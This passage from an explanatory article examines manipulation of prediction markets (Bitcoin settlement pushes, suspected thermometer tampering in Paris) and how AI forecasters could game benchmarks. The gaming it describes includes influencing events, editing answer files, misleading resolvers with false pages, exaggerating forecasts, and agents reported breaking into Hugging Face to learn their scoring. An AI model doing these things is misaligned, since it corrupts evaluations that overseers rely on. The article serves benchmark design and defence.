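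Two comparisons suggest that contract design matters a great deal. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract settled under the same rule, but order flow rose only about 7% just before its closes, with no detectable effect on the price and no reversal. The researchers measured this before the five-minute contract existed, so traders may not have learned the method yet. From 14 August 2026, Polymarket settled on the average price over the last 60 seconds instead of the price at a single instant. A push in the last ten seconds moves that average only a sixth as much.

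After the switch, the signs of manipulation largely disappeared, and large late orders against the favourite won no more often than the underdog did in normal periods. Dai and colleagues applied the same profit rule to the 79 days before the change and identified 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. In an equally long period afterwards, the same wallets made $8,000. Wallets that had only been lucky would also have made less afterwards, so the win rates are stronger evidence than the fall in profits. Publicity may also have reduced manipulation, since Bloomberg had reported the study's first version in July, two weeks before Polymarket announced the change. The researchers found no sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their orders over the whole minute.

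### A hot thermometer in Paris

The Bitcoin traders changed the event itself, since the price really moved, but a case from Paris seems to involve only the record. Polymarket took bets on the city's highest temperature each day and settled them using readings from the automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the readings jumped by 4°C and 5°C and set the high for the day, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On 15 April, the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and the humidity fell sharply at about the same time.

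A few people made large profits from the jumps. On 15 April, a trader bet $119 that the temperature would pass about 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Those odds implied a chance of about 0.6%. The stake was 20 times the trader's usual bet, and the trader later deleted the account. On 6 April, an account only a few days old had received more than $14,000, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026).

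The French weather service, Météo-France, has confirmed that it filed a police complaint about tampering. It told DL News that it did so because of "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data. Nobody has confirmed the method. Users of a weather forum suggested a battery-powered hairdryer, but Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim write in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the cause was still unknown. Press coverage from April describes an open investigation and names no culprit, so tampering remains a well-supported suspicion.

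An analysis that NPR cites found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the jump on 15 April. A rule that compared several stations would have caught the problem, because warming one thermometer does not affect readings at the others. But combining sources did not prevent manipulation in the Bitcoin case, because the exchanges influence each other's prices.

Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April but did not reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea. Critics pointed out that the bets still depended on a single data provider. Anyone willing to tamper with the thermometer at the first station could presumably tamper with the one at Le Bourget too.

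Using the daily maximum made the contract easier to manipulate, because a few minutes of false heat can set the day's highest reading. If the contract had used the 24-hour average temperature, a false rise of 5°C lasting a whole hour would have changed the result by only 5/24, or about 0.2°C.

When a question is resolved using news reports, anyone with a stake in the answer has a reason to pressure the reporter. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem.

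### How an AI forecaster's position differs

A trader makes the most money by bringing about an event the market thought unlikely. A forecaster graded by Brier score usually has the opposite incentive, because it does best when events are predictable.

In the nearly certain Bitcoin bets, where the underdog normally wins 1% of the time, a forecaster would do much better to leave the bet alone than to raise the underdog's chance to 34%. If it reports 1% and does nothing, its expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. If it raised the chance to 34%, its best forecast would be 34%, with an expected penalty of 0.34 × 0.66, or about 0.22.

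In the closest bets, however, the favourite won 59% of normal periods and 77% of those with large late orders in its favour. A forecaster that could cause this change would lower its expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.18. An AI system that influences events to improve its score is likely to be less conspicuous than the Bitcoin traders, because it would only make the results everyone expected happen a little more often.

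Some scoring schemes bring back the trader's incentive. *Foresight Arena*, for example, compares each forecast with the market price. Suppose the market price implies a 5% chance of an event, and the forecaster can raise the real chance to 34%. If it does so and reports 34%, its expected advantage over the market is (0.34 − 0.05)², or 0.084. If it instead left the event alone and knew that the real chance was 1%, its expected advantage would be only 0.0016. This kind of scoring therefore rewards a forecaster with influence for moving an event's probability away from the market price.

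An agent may also focus on the test instead of the event. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored. That evaluation was not a forecasting test, and learning how a score works is different from changing it. Still, an examiner can't assume that an agent will leave the scoring system alone.

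An agent that wanted a better score would also gain the most by tampering with the scoring system. In a test with 500 questions, complete control over one event that had a 70% chance would improve the average Brier score by 0.21/500, or about 0.0004. Editing the file of recorded answers could improve all 500 scores at once. The agent would gain far less from months of work on a software library, so the examiner should protect the answer file first.

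### Events beyond the forecaster's reach

The simplest defence is to ask about events that the forecaster has too little power to affect. For a model with ordinary internet access, national unemployment or the number of large earthquakes is a safer topic than the release date of a small software project.

A forecaster can sometimes change the answer even when the event is large, though. Bitcoin's market is enormous, but the bets depended on a few seconds of trading, sometimes on a quiet weekend. The examiner has to estimate how far the forecaster could move the measured quantity at the moment that decides the answer, and how close that quantity will probably be to the threshold. Questions with uncertain answers are the most useful for comparing forecasters, but a small change in the measured quantity is often enough to change those answers.

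One way to reduce this problem is to ask for a number instead of a yes or no. If the question is whether unemployment will be above 4.5%, a change of 0.1 percentage points may turn a no into a yes. If the question is what the rate will be, and the score depends on the size of the error, the same change affects the score only slightly.

Whether a forecaster can affect an event or its record also depends on who the forecaster is. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* mentions a US soldier who helped capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors charged him with using classified information to win more than $400,000 on related bets. The charge concerned what he knew, but someone in his position might also be able to affect what happens. Similarly, a question about an AI company's next product is a poor test for that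 company's own agents, which may be helping to build it.

A small amount of influence is tolerable if it affects few questions. Suppose an agent can raise the chance of an event from 70% to 90%, which lowers its expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.09. If it can do this on 5% of the questions, its average score improves by 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006, less than a third of the 0.02 gap between the best model and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025. If it can do this on half of them, the improvement is 0.06, and the test mostly measures influence.

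### Measurements that are hard to tamper with

Averaging over time protects against brief interference. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that averaging over even 60 seconds can be enough when a push is expensive to maintain. It works less well when tampering is easy to keep up, since someone with a hairdryer could stay for an hour or come back every day.

When a forecaster could tamper with one instrument, using several works better. If three separate weather stations each report a temperature and the middle value counts, someone who can heat only one of them can't move the result outside the range of the other two. The sources have to be independent. Ten news sites that copy the same agency report amount to one source, because changing the original changes all ten.

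The rules should also specify what happens if someone finds an error. An examiner can record a provisional answer, wait for the weather service or statistics office to check its data, and only then finalize the score. A benchmark can usually wait a few weeks because, unlike a prediction market, it has no customers who want to be paid quickly.

None of these measures helps if the forecaster has really changed the event for good, for example by writing the missing code.

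### Keeping the resolver separate

The resolver should never see the forecast. Many questions have a few borderline cases, and a person or program that knows the forecast may be biased towards it when deciding them. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives every event a 70% chance, for an expected penalty of 0.21. If 10% of the questions are unclear and the resolver always decides those in the forecaster's favour, the forecaster's penalty on them is only 0.09. The average penalty falls to 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.198. This reduction of 0.012 is more than half of the gap on ForecastBench.

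Hiding the forecast from whoever looks up the answer isn't always enough. In FutureSearch's test of its automatic question writer, Gemini 3 Pro was the best forecaster and also powered three of the four agents that looked up the answers. Even without seeing its forecasts, those agents may have misread a question the same way the forecaster did. FutureSearch's manual check found few wrong answers, which limits how much this can have mattered there, but it would be safer to have a different company's model or a person look up the answers.

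The forecaster can also influence how a question is resolved by changing what the resolver reads. If a resolver accepts search results too readily, as FutureSearch's sometimes did, a forecaster that can publish web pages might mislead it with a false announcement. The examiner can prevent this by limiting the resolver to a fixed list of sources that the forecaster cannot edit. The resolver should also save a copy of what it read, so that someone else can check the answer later.

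### Limiting tools and stakes

Dai and colleagues explain the Bitcoin trades with a model in which a manipulator pushes the price when the expected gain on the bet exceeds the cost of the push. A push that raises the chance of winning $10,000 by 20 percentage points is worth up to $2,000. An examiner can discourage manipulation by lowering the stakes or making each attempt more expensive.

The obvious step is to forbid an AI agent from holding bets on the test questions. The same rule should apply to the people who run it, since they could use its tools for their own benefit. Spreading the score over many questions also weakens the incentive to influence any one event, because each then has little effect on the score.

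Limiting tools makes the test less realistic, but less so if the examiner removes only the tools that let the agent act and keeps those that let it read. An agent can usually learn what it needs from search engines and saved documents, without an e-mail account, money or permission to post. Once it has submitted its forecast, it needs no tools for that question, so the examiner can end its session and cancel its passwords. If the agent has to keep working on other questions, its access should still exclude anything that could affect the ones awaiting an answer.

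In the model, market makers come to expect manipulation and react less to late orders, so manipulators hold back to ensure that their orders still move the price. But a thermometer doesn't correct for tampering, and the maintainers of a small software library may welcome a forecaster's help. The examiner therefore can't assume that other people will resist the forecaster's influence as market makers do.

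### How long to leave a question open

The fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract showed much less manipulation than the five-minute one. In Dai and colleagues' model, a longer wait can help because the price has usually moved too far from the line for one final push to bring it back. Before that push, ordinary traders place a number of orders, each of which moves the price up or down. If the number of orders is even, the push can decide the bet only if the buys and sells have exactly cancelled out. When 30% of the orders come from traders who know which way the price should go, the chance that they cancel out is 46% after two orders, 15% after ten and 1% after fifty.

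But this result depends on the manipulator acting only at the end. An agent that can act throughout the period may benefit from a longer wait. Suppose a question asks whether some quantity will end higher than it started, and the quantity changes at random each day with a standard deviation of 1. One agent can add 0.1 once, just before the question closes, and another can add 0.1 every day. If neither acts, the chance of a yes is 50%.

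| Days until the close | Chance of a yes after one late push | Chance of a yes after a push every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 50.8% | 69% |
| 100 | 50.4% | 84% |

Over 100 days, the random changes typically add up to about 10, because they partly cancel. A single push of 0.1 is negligible by comparison, but daily pushes of that size also add up to 10, because they all go in the same direction.

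The best length therefore depends on what the forecaster can do. A longer period is better when the danger is a brief, expensive push, as with the Bitcoin price, and a shorter one is better when effort accumulates. For example, an agent that contributes code can do little for version 3.0 in an afternoon, but three months would give it time to win the maintainers' trust and perhaps finish the release.

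Tampering with the record follows neither pattern. If a script will read the release page at midnight on 30 November, an agent needs access to the page only at that moment, whether the question has been open for a day or a year, though a longer wait gives it more time to gain that access. The examiner can make tampering harder by having the script save the page at random times while the question is open, and by checking any sudden change with the maintainers before recording an answer.

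## Whether training gives the model a reason to influence outcomes

An agent that could edit the release page won't necessarily do so. That depends largely on whether training has taught it to choose forecasts and actions for their effect on its score.

Developers usually train forecasting models by *gradient descent*, which adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) in small steps that would have reduced its error. The basic version calculates how a different forecast would have changed the error, treating the event as fixed. Suppose the maintainers of the software library react to a published forecast p so that the chance of a release is 0.42 + 0.4p. The average training step is then proportional to the gap between the forecast and that chance. The gap is zero at 70%, the accurate forecast, even though a forecast of 100% would get a better score. So it isn't obvious how a model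 would learn to exaggerate.

### How a model could learn it anyway

Hudson lists four ways this can happen. One is search, in which the model considers several possible forecasts and gives the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to in training. If it knows how the maintainers react, it will answer 100%. It can do this even if none of its forecasts in training affected anything. A developer could build in such a search by accident, for example by having a model draft ten forecasts and a program pick the one with the best predicted score.

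Selection among finished models can have the same effect. Developers and customers keep the models that did best. A model whose exaggerations made events more predictable will do well in that comparison, even if nobody notices why.

A model can also generalise badly from training on past events. As long as outcomes are fixed, "give the event's probability" and "give the forecast that will score best" produce the same answers, so training can't favour either rule. The answers can differ only once people read the forecasts and their reactions affect the outcome. The honest rule is simpler because the other also requires predicting how readers will react, but a capable model may be making such predictions anyway. An examiner could test which rule a model follows with invented questions that state how its forecast will affect the outcome. If the model is told that the event's chance will be 0.42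 + 0.4p, where p is its forecast, an honest model should answer 70% and a model that aims at its score should answer 100%. The result would be weaker evidence if the model recognised the question as a test.

The remaining possibility Hudson raises is that developers will build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, randomly changes a model and keeps the changes that improve its score, even if they do so by influencing the outcome.

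### Hidden incentives in a toy experiment

The clearest experiment on selection is several years old and used very small models. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change the data they later receive. In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would learn that behaviour with enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

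In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The honest prediction is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. This exaggeration adds at least 0.25 to the expected penalty in the current round but removes all uncertainty about the other number in the next. With plain gradient descent, the program's predictions stayed low, so it passed the test.

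Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They left the measure of error unchanged, yet large populations often learned to exaggerate. Copies that happened to exaggerate were given numbers that were easier to predict, so they scored well and were copied. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more common.

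The problem persisted even when each replacement looked at only a single round, although the benefit of exaggerating arrives a round later. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a copy that exaggerates now probably also exaggerated in the previous round, so its score already includes the benefit when the program compares scores. In a related test, cooperating loses half a point now and earns a full point in the next round. A learning method with no replacement step, set to count only its immediate reward, still mostly cooperated in three of five runs.

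The researchers also tried a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves the copies between parallel environments so that the benefit of each copy's exaggeration goes to another. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its original level in both tests. It did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made the model accurate sooner but also changed the users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at its task to exploit such an incentive. The researchers built a way to influence later data into all these environments, so the results show that a selection step can reveal a hidden incentive, but not how often that happens when developers train LLMs.

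### Training on events that are already over

A model can't change events that were over before training began. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on such events. For each example, they froze a collection of news articles at some date and generated a yes-or-no question about a later event. A date mask restricted the model to articles published by that date, though such masks can leak later information, as in any backtest.

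A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read later articles and recorded what had happened. It never saw the forecasts, and training did not change it, so the forecaster could not influence the answers. The forecaster could still have learned to predict Gemini's mistakes if they followed a pattern.

The reward was the log score. For each question, the model wrote four separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability, and training strengthened the ones that scored above the average of the four. The 5,120 training examples had forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and all the test questions were from February 2025 or later.

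| Model | Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions | Brier score on 500 generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Median of seven forecasts from the same model | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times as large | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |

The model's stated probabilities also came closer to how often the events happened. On the Metaculus questions, the average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 10. However, the untrained model was a weak starting point, barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25.

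*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports less encouraging results for learning from single outcomes. The right forecast for a fair coin is 50%, but a 90% forecast of heads scores better whenever the coin lands heads. In most of the paper's experiments on this problem, this noise in the scores harmed training, and training on outcomes rarely beat training that rewarded only a correctly formatted answer. Turtel and colleagues reduce the noise by comparing four forecasts of the same event, but an exaggerated forecast that turns out lucky still scores best in its group.

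When events are already decided, an exaggerated forecast scores worse on average, because the scoring rule is proper. Turtel and colleagues also used a fixed training procedure and did not pick a model by its results on held-out questions, so there was little opportunity for selection effects. Search and bad generalisation remain possible. Turtel and colleagues did not test what happens when the model's forecasts affect the events it learns from, though they say they are exploring such feedback loops.

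### Training on live outcomes

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on unresolved events. At 20:00 each day, the system gives an agent up to 500 questions that should resolve the next day. The agent must search the web at least once before it answers, and it attempts each question four times. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the Brier scores and updates the weights. After eight days of training, three small open models, with three to eight billion weights each, were generally more accurate on a common set of 500 questions.

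Such a system is trained by *reinforcement learning*, which tries out answers and strengthens those that score well, whatever made the score good. The rewards can therefore include the model's own effects on events. If each forecast had its own reader and its own event, training would move the model towards the forecast with the best score, which is 100% in the software example.

Comparing several attempts at the same question removes part of the reward for influencing the outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and in one of four attempts the agent posts a message that raises the chance to 90%. The system scores all four attempts against the same event. If they all report 70%, they get the same score, and training does not reinforce posting the message. But if the attempt that posted the message reports 90% while the other three still report 70%, its expected penalty is 0.09 and theirs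 is 0.13 each. Training then reinforces the combination of posting the message and forecasting its effect.

The agents in this experiment had little chance to influence outcomes, because their only tool was web search and they had about a day before each question resolved. Still, one sample question is about the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day, which resembles the Paris bets that someone probably manipulated. Han and colleagues discuss late answers and copying from prediction markets as limitations, but not influence on outcomes.

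Their system keeps a useful record of each attempt, with the time, every search and its results, the forecast, the outcome and the reward. An auditor could use it to reconstruct what the agent knew. To detect influence as well, the record would also need:

- everything the agent, its surrounding software and other copies of the model sent out before the question resolved, such as posts, messages, purchases and code;
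- who saw the forecast, and when;
- every question that failed to resolve on time, and the reason.

Han and colleagues discard unresolved questions, which made up about 36% of the total over five days. An agent that could delay the publication of an answer would therefore avoid the penalty for having forecast it wrongly.

The developer should then leave out of training every question whose outcome the agent could realistically have influenced. The developer has to decide this from the record of the agent's actions before anyone looks at the scores, because otherwise they might leave out questions just because the results are embarrassing. Keeping the forecasts sealed until the outcomes are known reduces the number of questions to exclude.

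### Where repeated retraining leads

A developer may want to publish a model's forecasts and retrain the model on the outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues studied this kind of repeated retraining. In each round, the new forecast is the one that would have been best for the outcomes that the previous forecast produced. If the previous forecast was p and the scoring rule is strictly proper, the new forecast is f(p), the probability of the event after p is published.

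Since the training treats those outcomes as given, it does not reward a forecast for changing them. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts settle at a fixed point. In the software example, the fixed point is 70%, even though a forecast of 100% would score best. Oesterheld and colleagues get similar results for repeated gradient descent. They also consider *no-regret* learning, in which the forecaster's average shortfall against the best alternative in hindsight shrinks to zero. In their version, this happens if and only if the forecaster's average prediction error also shrinks to zero.

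The conditions don't hold in Hudson's hospital example, where the doctors' reactions make every forecast wrong. Repeated retraining would make the model alternate between forecasts of 20% and 90%.

Even when the forecasts settle, the starting point may determine which fixed point they reach. In the bank run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are accurate. The 60% forecast is unstable because each round of retraining near it increases any error by about a fifth. The next table shows the forecast probability of a run for two newspapers whose first forecasts differ by ten percentage points.

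| Rounds of retraining | First forecast 55% | First forecast 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 65% |
| 5 | 45% | 72% |
| 10 | 22% | 83% |
| 15 | 10% | 89% |

After 15 rounds, both newspapers' forecasts are accurate to within about a percentage point. One newspaper has helped calm the depositors and the other has helped make a run probable, although training gave neither system a reason to favour its outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system could be safer than one that picks its fixed point to maximise its score. The benefit to the bank's depositors is modest, because nothing in the training steers the forecasts away from a run.

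Selecting between systems can also restore the preference. Suppose the highest fixed point were 95% instead of 90%. If a developer compared the two systems after their forecasts were published, the expected penalty would be about 0.05 for the system that forecasts 95% and 0.09 for the one that forecasts 10%. The developer would therefore keep the first system, whose forecast makes a run almost certain.

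### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues want to exclude this kind of selection from training altogether. Under their requirement, developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. This applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the weights, and the rule for choosing among *checkpoints*, the copies of a model saved during training.

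The formal version uses a symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling of the possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and respects the probabilities that the futures had to begin with. If Q is a predictor, σQ is the predictor that treats each future as Q treats its counterpart. The objective J must then satisfy

J(Q) = J(σQ),

and training must be as likely to lead from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′. If the process favoured one of two equally probable futures, swapping them would change its behaviour.

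In one of their examples, a marker starts at position 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so requiring accuracy wouldn't stop a predictor from steering the marker towards position 10.

A predictor with the required symmetry can't do this. Left and right were equally likely at the outset, so the probability it gives to a right step at position 3 must equal the probability it gives to a left step at position −3. Any pull towards 10 would therefore come with an equal pull towards −10. The symmetry does allow a pull towards 0, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also expect half-trained predictors to violate the symmetry through ordinary errors, so they require it only of the training process.

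The ban on choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment follows from the same idea. For example, one checkpoint might forecast 70% for the software release and another 100%.

| Where the developer measures the error | Checkpoint that says 70% | Checkpoint that says 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Stored events that happened 70% of the time | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| After publication, with maintainers who react | 0.21 | 0.18 |

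Both rows use the same formula, but in the second row the exaggerated forecast gets a better score because it changes the event. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lower error after deployment does by hand what the replacement step did in Krueger and colleagues' experiment.

Bengio and colleagues still want the predictor to understand its own influence. They train it to answer questions such as "if we publish q, how likely is the event?", treating publication as an outside intervention. The scaffolding then searches for a q that remains accurate after publication. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If there are none, it can use the value that comes closest. In the bank example, the predictor would report what follows from each possible forecast, and the scaffolding could publish 10%. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Superintelligent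 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggested asking for forecasts about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect.

The safety argument relies on the ban and also assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the result, that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, and that training uses a fixed dataset. Later outcomes may enter only as ordinary records in the data for a future training run. The design also excludes starting from an existing LLM, which is the usual way to build a forecaster and the one Turtel and colleagues used.

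Bengio and colleagues then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far even behind a safety filter. The bound is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and the factor by which training might increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small but do not measure them in a trained model. They also acknowledge that the formal requirement is hard to check from a model's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal ban is unresolved.

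The argument from rarity applies to elaborate harms, which would require many coordinated false answers. It applies much less well to a forecaster that only rounds confident predictions up, because that habit needs no coordination and is probably common. The ban on selecting by consequences is therefore the more useful part of the proposal for forecasting tests.

### Choosing the next model by its live score

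A benchmark can become part of training without anyone intending it. If a developer enters several systems in ForecastBench and builds its next system from the one that did best, live outcomes have helped select the model. This breaks the literal requirement even if no forecast affected anything, because Bengio and colleagues allow developers to choose checkpoints only by measures computed from the fixed data.

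If the forecasts stayed sealed and the systems had no other way to affect the events, their influence can't have affected the live scores, and choosing a system by its score rewards only accuracy. If the forecasts were public, or if copies of the candidate systems were already advising people who could affect the events, the scores may partly reflect that influence. The developer then can't tell from the ranking alone whether the winner was better at forecasting or had more influence.

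A developer's choice between trained systems exerts weak selection pressure compared with gradient descent. Picking one system out of 20 supplies at most about 4.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 20), and a developer may do it only a few times a year. These choices can favour a simple tendency that one of the systems already has, such as exaggerating whenever its forecasts are public, but they supply far too little information to build up a complicated plan for tampering with a resolver. Competition between companies applies similar pressure to a larger number of models.

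A stricter procedure is to wait until the questions have resolved and then test new, undeployed candidates on the stored outcomes. Suppose an old public model forecast a release at 100%, and that forecast raised the chance of the release to 82%. Over many such events, a candidate that forecasts 82% scores better than one that repeats the 100% forecast. Neither candidate could have influenced the outcomes, so the scores don't reward influence. But because the answers now exist, the test has all the leakage problems of a backtest.

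A developer can also keep the two uses apart by choosing the model on stored events and only then running the live test to measure how good the chosen model is. This works only if the developer doesn't respond to a disappointing live score by choosing a different checkpoint.

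## Scores used before the outcome arrives

ForecastBench's first round, in July 2024, included some ten-year forecasts. Nobody can score them until July 2034, when the models that made them will be long out of date. Paleka and colleagues still consider it the gold standard to forecast open questions and score the forecasts after the questions resolve. But questions about the distant future, which take the longest to resolve, are often the ones that matter most to people making large decisions.

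In the meantime, an examiner can score only the questions that have already resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in April 2026 these were only a fraction of the total and were disproportionately short-term questions built from data series. The superforecasters' July 2024 question set contained 90 market questions, of which Dominus counted 57 as resolved two years later.

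As in a backtest, the questions that resolve first aren't a fair sample. For example, "Will a human set foot on Mars by 2030?" can resolve early only as yes, so early scores on such questions favour forecasters who lean towards yes.

Early rankings can also change. ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard lists a system once at least 225 of its data questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters, but by mid-April only one still did. The Forecasting Research Institute says its own analysis suggests that these early results are robust. In July, it counted 17 submissions above the superforecasters.

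The alternative is a *stand-in score*, which an examiner computes before resolution from something other than the outcome, such as the market price, the model's own later forecast, or the logical consistency of the model's answers. A forecaster can affect these more easily than the outcome.

### Scoring against the crowd

ForecastBench provisionally scores forecasts on open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. If the crowd forecast was 70%, a forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.01, the square of the difference. Karger and colleagues justify this by noting that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer.

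The published comparison of models with superforecasters mixed provisional and final scores. The main leaderboard may since have stopped counting open questions. Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score for August 2026 from their 57 resolved questions alone, which would be unlikely if open questions still counted.

Scoring against a good market price depends less on luck than scoring against the outcome. Suppose an event's true probability and its market price are both 70%. A forecast of 70% gets a provisional penalty of zero and a forecast of 80% gets 0.01, so the better forecast scores better on a single question. When scored against the outcome, the 80% forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

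The market can also be wrong. If the price is 60% and the real chance is 70%, a forecaster that gives 70% has a penalty of 0.01, and one that copies the price has none. A forecaster does best under this score by giving the price it expects on the scoring date, whatever it believes about the event. One that knows better than the market therefore gets no credit until the price moves or the question resolves.

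Soon after the forecast date, copying the market price is very hard to beat because the price has barely moved. In the original design, even a missing answer did well because the program filled it in with the crowd's forecast from the due date. Karger and colleagues acknowledged some people might find this too generous, but they didn't want to give an advantage to teams that simply collected prices from the market websites.

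### How the forecaster can affect a price

A forecaster that can't affect the event may still be able to affect the price, most simply by publishing its forecast. Suppose the market price implies a 60% chance of the release of version 3.0, the forecaster publishes 90%, and traders respond by moving the price a third of the way towards the forecast, to 70%. The provisional penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.04, although nobody has learned anything about the release. If traders moved the price all the way to the published forecast, any forecast would get a perfect score.

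This influence doesn't reward exaggeration, unlike influence on the event. In the example, the penalty is always 4/9 of what it would have been without the traders' reaction, so copying the price is still the best strategy. But the reaction makes any forecaster that traders follow look more accurate than it is. Sealing the forecast until the provisional score is final prevents this.

Sealing doesn't stop a forecaster with money, or the people who run it, from trading to move the price. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated such attempts with an *agent-based model*, a program in which many artificial traders follow simple rules. In each run, 100 traders bet on an election over 100 rounds. They all saw noisy signals of public opinion, which drifted at random, and the price rose or fell with the balance of their orders. The researchers then added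 a "whale", a trader with far more money than the others and a fixed belief that was ten percentage points too high.

The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error, which made it roughly 67 times as rich as the average trader. Smart and colleagues also derived a formula for the price error. In a simplified version of the market, traders place orders in proportion to their money and to the gap between their belief and the price. If the whale has a share ρ of the money and believes W, and the others believe the true value η on average, buying and selling balance when

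(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0,

where m is the price. The price error is therefore

m − η = ρ(W − η).

With 40% of the money and a belief ten points too high, the whale raises the price by four points. The same formula implies that a whale who trades as if the event were certain, when the true value is 50%, could cause the same error with only 8% of the money. The 40% threshold isn't a general measure of how safe prices are, because it depends on the whale's error being fairly modest, and Smart and colleagues caution that it will vary with the market.

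The distortion lasted longer when the other traders were slow to change their minds or treated the price as evidence. In simulations where the whale had 30% of the money, a small or moderate tendency to follow the price made little difference, but when traders relied on it entirely, the price recovered more slowly and swung back and forth. Several AI models copy the market prices they see, so if such models traded in large numbers, they could help keep a false price in place.

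Older research is more reassuring about price manipulation. In the literature that Dai and colleagues review, Rhode and Strumpf (2008) found that documented attempts to manipulate prices had only temporary effects. In laboratory markets, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) found that other traders anticipated the manipulators' orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. These findings don't cover traders who change the outcome on which a market settles, as some Bitcoin traders probably did.

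Smart and colleagues point out that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from sites with strict limits on each trader. PredictIt capped a position at $3,500 in 2025, whereas Kalshi has announced it can handle single trades of up to $100 million. In 2024, a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump temporarily raised his odds on Polymarket.

Even a temporary change in the market price can improve a forecaster's score if the examiner reads the price on a known date. A forecaster that has said 90% lowers its penalty from 0.040 to 0.026 if it can raise the price from 70% to 74% for the hour in which the examiner reads it. The examiner can make this much harder by averaging the price over several weeks or by choosing the time of the reading at random afterwards. Using busy markets, as ForecastBench tries to do, also helps. Where a site publishes an average of its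 users' forecasts, a forecaster may need only extra accounts, not money, to move the average.

Prices can affect scores even after questions resolve, because ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error on the due date from each forecaster's own. If the real chance and the price are both 70%, and someone pushes the price down to 60% on the due date, the market's expected squared error rises from 0.21 to 0.22. The question then looks harder, and every forecaster's adjusted score improves by 0.01. This doesn't affect the ranking within a round, but it would favour that round's forecasters over the superforecasters of 2024. One such push has a negligible effect among 250 market questions, so a manipulator would have to distort many prices on the same day.

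### Scoring a forecast against a later one

An examiner can also compare a model's forecast with the forecast it makes later, when it knows more. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal by Arun that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, applies this idea to training.

The proposal applies to models that care mainly about rewards they will receive soon. Arun imagines a model in 2032 that makes better one-month forecasts than the best human superforecasters. When asked in August about the presidential election in November, it gives a polished argument that turns out to be poor. During training, its developers could check short-term forecasts against events, but they graded long-term ones immediately by how convincing they looked. So the model learned to write convincing answers to long-term questions, although it could have made accurate forecasts.

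Recursive forecasting replaces the three-month forecast with a chain of one-month forecasts. In August, developers ask the model to predict its September forecast, which will in turn predict its October forecast. The next table shows an invented example in which the candidate wins.

| Date | What the model forecasts | Forecast | What the developers compare it with | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
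| 7 August | Its September forecast | 60% | 70%, its answer in September | 0.01 |
| 7 September | Its October forecast | 70% | 80%, its answer in October | 0.01 |
| 7 October | The election | 80% | 100%, because the candidate won | 0.04 |

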